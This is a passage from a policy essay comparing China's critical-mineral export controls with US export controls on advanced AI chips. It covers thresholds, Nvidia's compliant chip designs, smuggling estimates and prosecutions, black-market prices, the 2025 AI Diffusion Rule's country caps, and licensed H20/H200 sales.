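Shipments of gallium to the United States did not recover. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it had received no permits to export them to American customers. Hart and Funaiole consider four explanations: a backlog of applications, concern about military use, an advantage for Chinese manufacturers, and a wish to keep leverage over Washington. A backlog becomes less plausible with every month. In 2026, the US approved far larger chip sales than the text of its rule suggested, whereas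 China's licensing authority restricted trade even after the ban had formally stopped.

On November 24, 2026, a week after another Trump–Xi summit, China extended the suspension from November 28 to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension lasts two months, while the previous suspension lasted a year. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals to US* (2026) said the extension roughly matched the timing of the trade truce. As of early December 2026, American civilian buyers can apply for licenses. The ban on military users and uses remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The wider ban will return in late January unless China extends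 the suspension again.

### The cap and the ban compared

The rare-earth quota applied to every foreign buyer. Metal resold from Japan to the United States had already counted against the quota when it left China, so only smuggling out of China could push exports above the cap. The ban applied only to the United States, so buyers in any other country could potentially resell to it. For antimony, this seems to have largely kept the ban from limiting the quantity that reached the United States, at least in its first five months, though American buyers paid more. A chip ban aimed at China can be evaded in the same way. The exporter can make this harder by also limiting sales to third countries, but then allies bear part of the burden.

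A ban is also easier to evade when buyers need only small quantities. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that an American THAAD missile defense battery needs roughly 77 kilograms of gallium. One importer's 200 kilograms a month would therefore be enough for two batteries. Large AI developers, by contrast, need far too many chips for smugglers to hide in a few parcels.

Quotas and bans both gave users a reason to find substitutes. The rare-earth restrictions lasted long enough for substitution to appear in patents and exports. For gallium, the evidence so far is mainly recycling and new production projects that will not reach full capacity before mid-2027. The Pentagon and other US agencies are paying for some of these projects, which may well continue even if China lifts its controls, because buyers now know that it can restore them within days.

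The quota and the ban were useful in different kinds of bargaining. The quota let China offer companies cheap materials in return for factories and technology, but it was much less useful for settling disputes with other governments, because China had justified it as conservation and could not openly trade it away. The ban suits those disputes better because China can easily suspend it for a fixed period and renew it before the next meeting. It is unclear, though, what China has gained from the ban. The United States paused its export controls on affiliates of listed Chinese companies as part of the Busan truce, but by then China had also restricted several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and those restrictions probably did more to secure the pause.

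Some of these differences may have causes other than the choice between a cap and a ban. China's rare-earth exports were worth $3.4 billion in 2011, while the world uses less than 1,000 tons of gallium a year, worth under $1.9 billion even at the record price. The quota system lasted about 15 years and the full ban 11 months. In the 2000s, customs officers also had to deal with thousands of small mines that local governments often tolerated. By 2025, the government was running a national campaign against mineral smuggling, with prison terms of more than five years in serious cases.

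## The US ban on advanced chip sales to China

The US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China has lasted more than four years, far longer than China's full ban on mineral exports. BIS has rewritten it several times, at first because Nvidia designed chips that fell just outside it and later because banned chips kept reaching China through other countries.

### The 2022 line and the chips designed to pass it

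Laptops and game consoles, like AI servers, contain processors that multiply matrices, and banning all such chips would have ended most of America's chip trade with China for little gain in security. The October 2022 rule therefore applied only to chips that had both a computing power of at least 4,800, on the scale BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), and a connection to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip at the time, had a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS presumably chose the thresholds with it in mind.

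Connection speed matters because chips that train a model together spend part of their time waiting for each other's results. But the ban covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could choose which feature to weaken. Within about a month it announced the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and in 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified H100.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Banned in 2022 | Banned in 2023 |
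|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no | yes |

The new chips were only 10% to 30% less powerful in practice than the originals, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS.

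Any performance threshold gives sellers an incentive to make chips that fall just below it, because those chips are legal to export and almost as useful as chips just above it. To get below the threshold, a seller will cut whichever of the measured features its customers value least. Nvidia responded to the limit on performance by making slightly worse chips, whereas Japanese automakers responded to a limit on the number of cars they could export by making better ones.

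In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the ban. BIS also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they packed that performance into a small area. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling a lower tier of chips to China, which for most designs began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370.

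A stricter limit also covers products with other uses. The 2023 rule covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, and Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers. BIS had some reason to include the card, since AI developers can use gaming cards too. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that Chinese buyers were repurposing them for AI.

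BIS took a year to close the gap. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, testified to Congress that Nvidia's sales in China exceeded $9 billion in that year, about a fifth of its revenue. The chips already sold remained usable after the rule changed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it used H800s to train V3 and R1, the models that made it famous around the start of 2025.

### Chinese companies outside China

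If a ban covers only shipments to China, a Chinese company can buy the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore. On November 17, 2023, BIS began requiring a license for these sales as well. The requirement applies wherever the buyer operates, as long as the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 later put this requirement in doubt. BIS moved the part that covered the most powerful chips into the new rule's worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so exporters could argue that the older requirement had lapsed too. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that on May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for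 Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress.

BIS responded on Sunday, May 31. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. Until further notice, BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide."

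The requirement still has gaps. It applies only to destinations outside the United States, so a Chinese-owned company can buy the chips there. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two such Nvidia customers. The requirement also depends on who owns the chips, and until November 2026 BIS left Chinese companies largely free to rent them from foreign owners.

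### How many chips smugglers brought in

Smuggling seems to have been minor while Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. The timing fits the theory that legal chips displace smuggled ones, though demand for AI chips was also rising fast by then.

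Smugglers typically buy through companies in third countries that conceal where the chips will end up. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify likely pathways, including purchases by Chinese universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

Grunewald and Fist have twice estimated how many banned AI chips are smuggled into China. In October 2023 they gave even odds that smugglers, if they made a concerted effort, would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. By June 2025 they thought about 140,000 had been smuggled in that year. They reached the later figure by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell, based on press reports, and repeating the calculation with many different guesses. The results ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, they found 132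 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI discounted these allegations for error, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion. The second multiplies the number of traders inside China by their likely sales, as Grunewald and Fist did. The medians were about 530,000 from diversion and 700,000 from resale. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

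| Estimate (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none |
| ChinaTalk, chips | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Epoch AI, H100 equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The figures for all three estimates are from Epoch AI. The ChinaTalk estimate, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, extends Grunewald and Fist's model by a year, so it is not independent. Computing power rose faster than the number of chips in 2025 because, in Epoch AI's view, about half of that year's smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series.

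The diversion estimate would be half as large if investigators found half of all diversion instead of a quarter. Nearly 90% of the alleged total comes from servers made by the American company Super Micro and from chips that went missing at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rents chips to Chinese customers. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If so, the alleged total falls by about 40%. But Grunewald also cites a report, based on two people who know the alleged organizer, that a single network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together.

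### Why the latest estimates are higher

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI put the smuggled share at about a third, but it counted only chips that had physically entered China. Both estimates could be right. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. If that was slightly more than half of the compute available to Chinese companies, the total was about 2.3 million, including 660,000 smuggled and roughly 440,000 rented abroad. This shows only that the estimates are compatible, because Grunewald was writing almost a year later.

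*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure for smuggling. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the electricity they use. The Super Micro case allows a rough conversion to a number of chips. Grunewald reports that the $2.5 billion of servers in that case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100 equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is around 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100 equivalents, about three times Epoch AI's total.

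The extra year accounts for part of the difference. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026 in public statistics alone, which at Super Micro's prices would be about 620,000 H100 equivalents. Adding that to Epoch AI's total gives almost 1.3 million. The rest would have to come from SemiAnalysis's private data and from chips re-exported from the United States, which the firm believes are the largest source.

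Trade statistics can reveal shipments that no investigator has noticed. Buying and selling advanced chips is legal in China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than from officials in the exporting country. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

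Gaps between countries' trade records distorted some estimates of refrigerant smuggling, and they can mislead here too. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. But China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went next, so a legal server sent through Malaysia also widens the gap. The unit values are more convincing evidence of smuggling. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. A few may have held licensed H200s, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of those chips had entered mainland China by November 2026, too few to explain $11 billion of trade.

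### Prosecutions

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors valued the company's exports and attempted exports of Nvidia chips at $160 million or more. Citing the plea deal, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. The Justice Department announced the case on December 8, 2025. The same day, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, which overshadowed the announcement, according to The Wire China (2026).

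The Super Micro case is far larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company with smuggling servers to China, and a company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the other servers went there too. Electricity figures give this some support, since Thailand's data centers have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts and these servers would need more than 100.

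In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over more than $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) describes this arrest and other cases in which investigators reconstructed the shipments from business records months or years later. By then the chips are usually in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Other governments have also begun to prosecute. Taiwan has charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026).

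A few convictions may not deter many people while smuggling is so profitable. Grunewald and Fist estimated that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's $55 million enforcement budget. Yet black-market prices rose sharply after the arrests of 2026, which suggests that the arrests had an effect.

### Black-market prices

Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023), in *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, found traders in Shenzhen asking $20,000 for an A100, twice the usual price. Two large H100 orders in Epoch AI's list from 2024 sold for about 1.3 and 2 times the manufacturer's price. The markup on a server with eight B300s, the best Nvidia server on the Chinese black market, went from almost nothing to very large within a year. Pan, Mo and Chen reported the rise for Reuters in April 2026, and The Next Web (2026) gives the earlier Chinese price and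 a US list price of about $550,000. The September and October prices come from Caijing magazine's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), and the November price comes from Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Approximate multiple of US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 |
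| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | 2.1 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | 4 |
| October 10, 2026 | over 17 million yuan | 4.6 |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The price in late 2025 suggests that smuggling was very cheap, but the ban may still have reduced demand. Pan and colleagues report that many large Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of US sanctions. If the largest buyers stay away, the remaining demand may be small enough for smugglers to meet at close to the list price. Some of the later price rise may have come from these companies finding ways to use the chips without owning them. Grunewald cites financing filings showing that the Chinese developer Moonshot rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

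The markups of autumn 2026 are too large to reflect the risk of seizure alone. If lost goods were a smuggler's only extra cost, a price of 4.6 times the list price would mean that 78% of shipments never arrived. Penalties and payments to middlemen explain some of the rest, but much of it is probably a scarcity premium charged by sellers who still have servers. The prices of older chips support this. By June 2026, servers with A100s, a model from 2020, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Many of them must already have been in China and didn't need to be smuggled in, so their prices rose mainly because alternatives were scarce.

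Nvidia and the server makers receive the list price, and the US government collects nothing. In October, the traders between the factory and the final buyer shared about $2 million per server, before their costs. Caijing describes restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners rushing into the business. One broker spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a deal. One night he waited outside a hotel with 40 or 50 other people, hoping to meet a man who owned servers, and found that they were all middlemen too. Anne Krueger described this kind of waste in the competition for licenses. With so many brokers and fake offers, some quoted prices may be higher than what buyers pay.

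Higher prices do not prove that fewer chips got through, because demand from Chinese AI companies was growing quickly. The trade data in Nanos and colleagues show that the average value of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia jumped in 2026, so smugglers may have delivered more computing power than in 2025 and still fallen further short of demand.

### What the ban achieved

Judging the ban requires an estimate of what China would have bought without it. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents was about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the last year of A800 and H800 sales. With the same share of the world's AI compute, it would have had 4.4 million H100 equivalents. That is probably too high, because Chinese companies had reason to stockpile chips in 2023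 and American companies have since greatly increased their AI spending. With a 15% share, China would have had 3.3 million.

Chinese companies actually had access to about 2.3 million chips, including smuggled and rented ones. By this rough calculation, the ban reduced their computing power by 30% to 48%. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the reduction was at most about a quarter and may have been close to zero. The ban has probably been worthwhile for a government that wants the largest possible lead in computing power, but the uncertainty about smuggling is nearly as large as the ban's estimated effect.

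Chinese developers have behaved as if the ban hurts them. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose training hardware is known were trained on Chinese chips, according to Grunewald and Fist.

The ban has given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese companies had 41%. China's government also contributed to this shift by restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, after the US had allowed its sale again.

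## Country limits in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

Smugglers could get banned chips into China partly because buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore could import as many as they wanted. In its final week, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip sales to most of the world. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The Trump administration dropped it two days before the deadline. The caps were never enforced, so nobody has observed how many chips would have been smuggled despite them. Arguments for or against the caps rest on their design and on what was already known about smuggling.

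### Which countries faced a cap

The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then exempted some buyers and capped others. BIS (2025) lists 18 allies whose companies could import freely: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The existing ban continued for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The caps applied to all other countries, about 150 by the count in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). This group included Poland, Israel, Switzerland, India and Yemen.

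The limits depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. The German branch of an Indian company, for example, could not use the exemption for allies.

The rule would have relaxed controls for some capped countries. Since 2023, buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for any quantity of these chips. The rule would have let them make small purchases without one.

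### How much each buyer could have

BIS set the country cap at a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,831, so the cap equaled 49,901 H100s, usually rounded to 50,000. If a country used up its cap in 2025, BIS would deny further applications until it set a new allocation. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could have its cap doubled.

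Chips that a company imported under the small-order allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year needed no license and didn't count against the country cap.

Large data center operators could apply for separate ceilings. Those headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could seek approval as a Universal Validated End User, which let them build in any country outside the banned group. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

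An approved national operator (National Validated End User) could come from any country outside the banned group, but it needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build data centers. The cap on its chip imports rose over time.

The last column of the table shows how many GB300s, a top Nvidia chip from late 2025, each limit would have allowed.

| Buyer in a capped country | Limit (million TPP) | H100 equivalents | GB300s |
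|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 450 |
| All other unapproved buyers together, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| The same, with a government agreement | 1,580 | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| One approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| One approved national operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 71,200 |
| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

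BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved operators did not count against the country cap. The cap therefore did not limit the total number of chips in a country. A global operator with the equivalent of 3 million H100s could have put 210,000 of them in Malaysia, more than four times Malaysia's cap, and other approved operators could have added their own.

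### Fewer chips under the same cap

A cap fixed in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converted the country cap into numbers of newer chips and, assuming that performance doubles every 1.9 years, of a typical top chip in 2027. The last column below shows the effect if BIS had instead capped the number of chips at 50,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips allowed under the TPP cap | H100 equivalents under a cap of 50,000 chips |
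|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 114,000 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 190,000 |
| 2027 chip (estimate) | 124,000 | 6,400 | 392,000 |

Under a cap on units, a country's permitted computing power would have grown almost eightfold without any change to the cap. Sellers would also have had a reason to fill the cap with their best models, as Japanese automakers did. The TPP cap avoids both problems, but it keeps a country's limit fixed while computing power grows elsewhere. By CSIS's estimate, 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion, roughly the price of one large data center project. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) points out that one cloud company building a cluster of 13,000 GB300s would have used up a country's entire cap.

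The GB300's high rating also makes the cap stricter than it looks. The rating is based on the chip's speed with 4-bit numbers, which is especially high. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, a GB300 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, but it counts as 3.8 toward the cap.

The limits on global operators worked differently because they were percentages. A company could raise its limit in India by building more in Texas. The limits would never become outdated, but they might become too loose for a government worried about the absolute size of foreign clusters.

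### What the caps were for

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over other governments.

The rule was meant in part to stop the resale of chips to China. Smuggling had grown in Southeast Asia since the 2023 license requirements for the Middle East and Central Asia. A worldwide cap was meant to leave fewer spare chips in any country, so that controls would no longer have to follow smuggling from region to region. In the Super Micro case, the Bangkok company allegedly bought about 141,000 H100 equivalents, almost three times what all unapproved buyers in Thailand together could have licensed in three years under the rule. To buy that many, the company would have had to apply for approval as an operator, report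 on its chips twice a year and provide a list of its customers. It would also have had to explain how it could verify that chips stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

The administration also wanted the largest clusters in trusted places. It was particularly concerned about models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which CSIS put at ten times the threshold that models like GPT-4 had passed. The country cap could not have prevented such training by itself. If 50,000 H100s run at 40% of their rated speed, they perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in 59 days. A developer limited to a small order of 1,700 H100s would need almost five years. The cap would have made it hard for several companies in one country to train at that scale, but one company could have done so if it obtained most of the allocation. Approved operators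 could have had far more chips, so BIS relied on their promise not to train such models outside the United States and the allied countries. It also controlled exports of the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) unless the developer published them.

The rule gave Washington leverage by letting it offer more chips in return for cooperation. Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule as using computing power to shape how AI spreads around the world. Approved operators had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and a national operator from a capped country generally needed an agreement between its government and Washington. Rhodium Group infers in *Silent Saboteurs* that the administration also wanted to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure. That goal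 is hard to separate from the security aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails."

### Who would have earned the rent

BIS would not have charged for the licenses or auctioned them, so the US government would have collected none of the quota rent. The caps would have created little rent in most countries, because a cap that nobody reaches does not raise prices, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that most data centers contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips. The rent would have been concentrated in a few countries with ambitious data center plans, above all Malaysia. CSIS expected Malaysia's data center capacity to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's newest chips. At the electricity use reported in the Super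 Micro case, 50,000 chips need about 60 megawatts, less than 4% of the capacity designed for those newest chips.

In such a country, Nvidia could have raised its prices to unapproved buyers, as a dominant seller facing a cap would. But those buyers could have rented computing power from an approved operator instead, which would have limited how much more they would pay for chips. Much of the extra profit from the cap would have gone to the approved operators through higher rental prices. CSIS expected owners of data center buildings to do badly because they had borrowed heavily and could not leave their racks empty for months while waiting for approval. They would probably have leased their space to American cloud companies that could move in at once.

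The rule would also have encouraged companies to compete for licenses before they needed them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* predicted that companies would submit unfinished purchase agreements to reserve part of a country's cap. BIS had not said how it would choose between applicants when too little of the cap was left for all of them.

Patel and colleagues called the result "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google." A percentage limit does favor larger operators. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia, while one with 3 million could have put 210,000 there. Brookings expected the approved companies to grow close to the officials who supervised them and to use that position to keep newcomers out.

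Smaller companies did have other ways to obtain chips. A European or Malaysian cloud company could apply to become a national operator, with a limit of up to 320,000 H100 equivalents in each country. Patel and colleagues themselves expected the rule to leave most of the largest specialist AI cloud companies unaffected, including CoreWeave, Nebius and the Emirati company G42. They also found that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would bring it to its limit there, and that Oracle, another large American company, was far over its own limit. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and campaigned against the rule. Favoring large operators also had a security benefit, since BIS can audit a few big companies more easily than thousands of small ones.

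The charge seems right about the rule's likely effect, but benefiting from a rule is poor evidence of having written it. The 7% limit is the weakest part of the defense. The Carnegie Endowment, which supported much of the rule, thought this limit added little security beyond the other requirements and recommended removing it. Removing it would have reduced the rent by letting more approved operators compete in the countries where chips were scarcest.

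### Objections from Nvidia, allies and think tanks

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" (Fortune, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls*, 2025) and accused the administration of "attempting to rig market outcomes and stifle competition" (heise online, *New export restrictions*). The company had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but its losses might have been smaller than its language suggests. Patel and colleagues thought the caps might not reduce total shipments much, because companies would move their projects to exempt countries or to approved operators. CSIS thought Australia, with about 3 gigawatts planned, would probably benefit most among the allies.

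The European Union objected because the rule divided its members. The country list exempted ten and capped the other 17. Tom's Hardware's *EU protests new US AI chip restrictions* describes the EU's effort to have the rule changed. Poland and the Baltic states were capped despite their strong support for American security policy. CSIS suggested that Washington wanted partners with export controls as strict as its own, and that this test excluded some loyal allies. Carnegie Endowment considered these countries a low smuggling risk and proposed exempting the whole EU, along with Israel and Switzerland. It also wanted a higher cap for India and a clear way for capped countries to earn an exemption. Exempting the whole EU would have suited its single market, where smugglers of refrigerant gas had already shown how easily goods can move from a loosely controlled member state to a strictly controlled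 one.

Brookings argued more broadly that if the United States rationed its chips, the capped countries would build supply chains without American technology, and Chinese chipmakers would gain customers. Defenders of the rule answered that China had too few chips to offer. CSIS cited a forecast that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million in the United States, most of them much more powerful. China would probably keep most of its production for itself.

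That answer is convincing for 2025 but less so for later years. CSIS expected wealthy countries under the cap to look for a "Third Way," designing simpler chips and relying on open models, many of them Chinese. A cap that allowed fewer chips each year would have strengthened their incentive to do so. China's rare-earth restrictions had similarly pushed foreign users toward substitutes.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Patel and colleagues thought the rule was justified if AI would determine the balance of world power within a few years, but shortsighted if AI's economic effects took longer. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) took the first view. It endorsed the rule's security objectives and argued that the rule could help preserve American leadership at a critical moment "despite its risks."

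### Where the caps would probably have leaked

The small-order exception was the most obvious weakness. Ten companies using their full allowance for three years could have imported as much as the whole country cap, and 30 could have done so in one year. Each allowance of H100s would have cost about $42 million, so the cost of registering extra companies would have been trivial by comparison. The EU's refrigerant quota had already attracted shell companies in this way.

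To prevent such splitting, the rule counted companies with the same ultimate owner as one buyer, prohibited resale within the country, and required exporters to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. But BIS relied on buyers to state truthfully how much they had already received, and exporters could not see each other's sales to the same buyer. The Carnegie Endowment proposed lowering the allowance to about 300 H100s and doubling it each year for three years. That would have made shell companies less useful at first, but by the fourth year the allowance would have been 2,400 H100s, more than under the original rule.

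A smuggler could also have bought chips openly under a country's cap and resold them to China. The cap would have limited the volume from each country, but about 150 countries had one. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 480,000 H100s was smuggled into China in 2025, which would have fit within ten countries' caps. Smugglers would have needed more front companies and licenses, which would have raised their costs and left more records, but a determined network could still have obtained enough chips.

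### Negotiated volumes for the Gulf

On May 13, 2025, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and his administration was already negotiating chip volumes country by country.

Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers there. The White House said the Emirates had agreed to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as their own. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s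 each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The same week, Saudi Arabia raised its general pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, though this was not made in exchange for the chips.

Each of these authorizations covered 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100s. That is 2.7 times the country cap and more than the doubled cap would have allowed. It also exceeds the ceiling for an approved national operator at the end of 2025, but is less than half the ceiling for the end of 2026. The preliminary Emirati agreement provided for far more. If its chips were GB300s, G42's share for one year would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's ceiling for a national operator through 2027.

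The investment conditions resemble a charge for the license, but the Treasury does not collect the money and the investor still owns what it builds. The United States gains only from investment that would not have happened otherwise, which is hard to establish for Gulf funds that already invest heavily there. The Carnegie Endowment had recommended a different condition, that Gulf investors stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. It also warned that officials could not negotiate dozens of such deals at once. Under Biden, the agreement between Microsoft and G42 alone had taken months.

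### The 2026 proposal and formal repeal

In 2026 the Commerce Department worked on rules that would have set license conditions by order size. Officials also considered requiring foreign buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* points out that the Diffusion Rule had never required this. The department denied that it was bringing the old rule back. Conditions based on order size would be easier to administer than the caps because they do not require a running total for each country. However, they give buyers the same reason to split their orders and do not limit how many chips a country accumulates.

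BIS formally removed the country caps and operator ceilings on November 19, 2026, in the rule that also restricted remote access. BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and its claim to authority over foreign-made chips wherever they are sold. According to Morrison Foerster, it also began requiring licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. American cloud companies therefore kept an advantage in these markets. Allied-country companies that the Diffusion Rule would have let in as global operators now need a license for each sale.

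## Licensed H20 and H200 sales to China

Within months of dropping caps on chip exports to most of the world, the Trump administration allowed limited sales to China. It first took 15% of the revenue and later imposed a 25% tariff, and in January 2026 it added a cap. The cap has had little effect so far because China's government has let in far fewer chips than the United States approved.

### From the H20 to the H200

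In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, which stopped sales. The government agreed to allow them again in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308. The agreement set no public limit on quantity, so it worked like a tariff. It probably raised little money, since Beijing was soon discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

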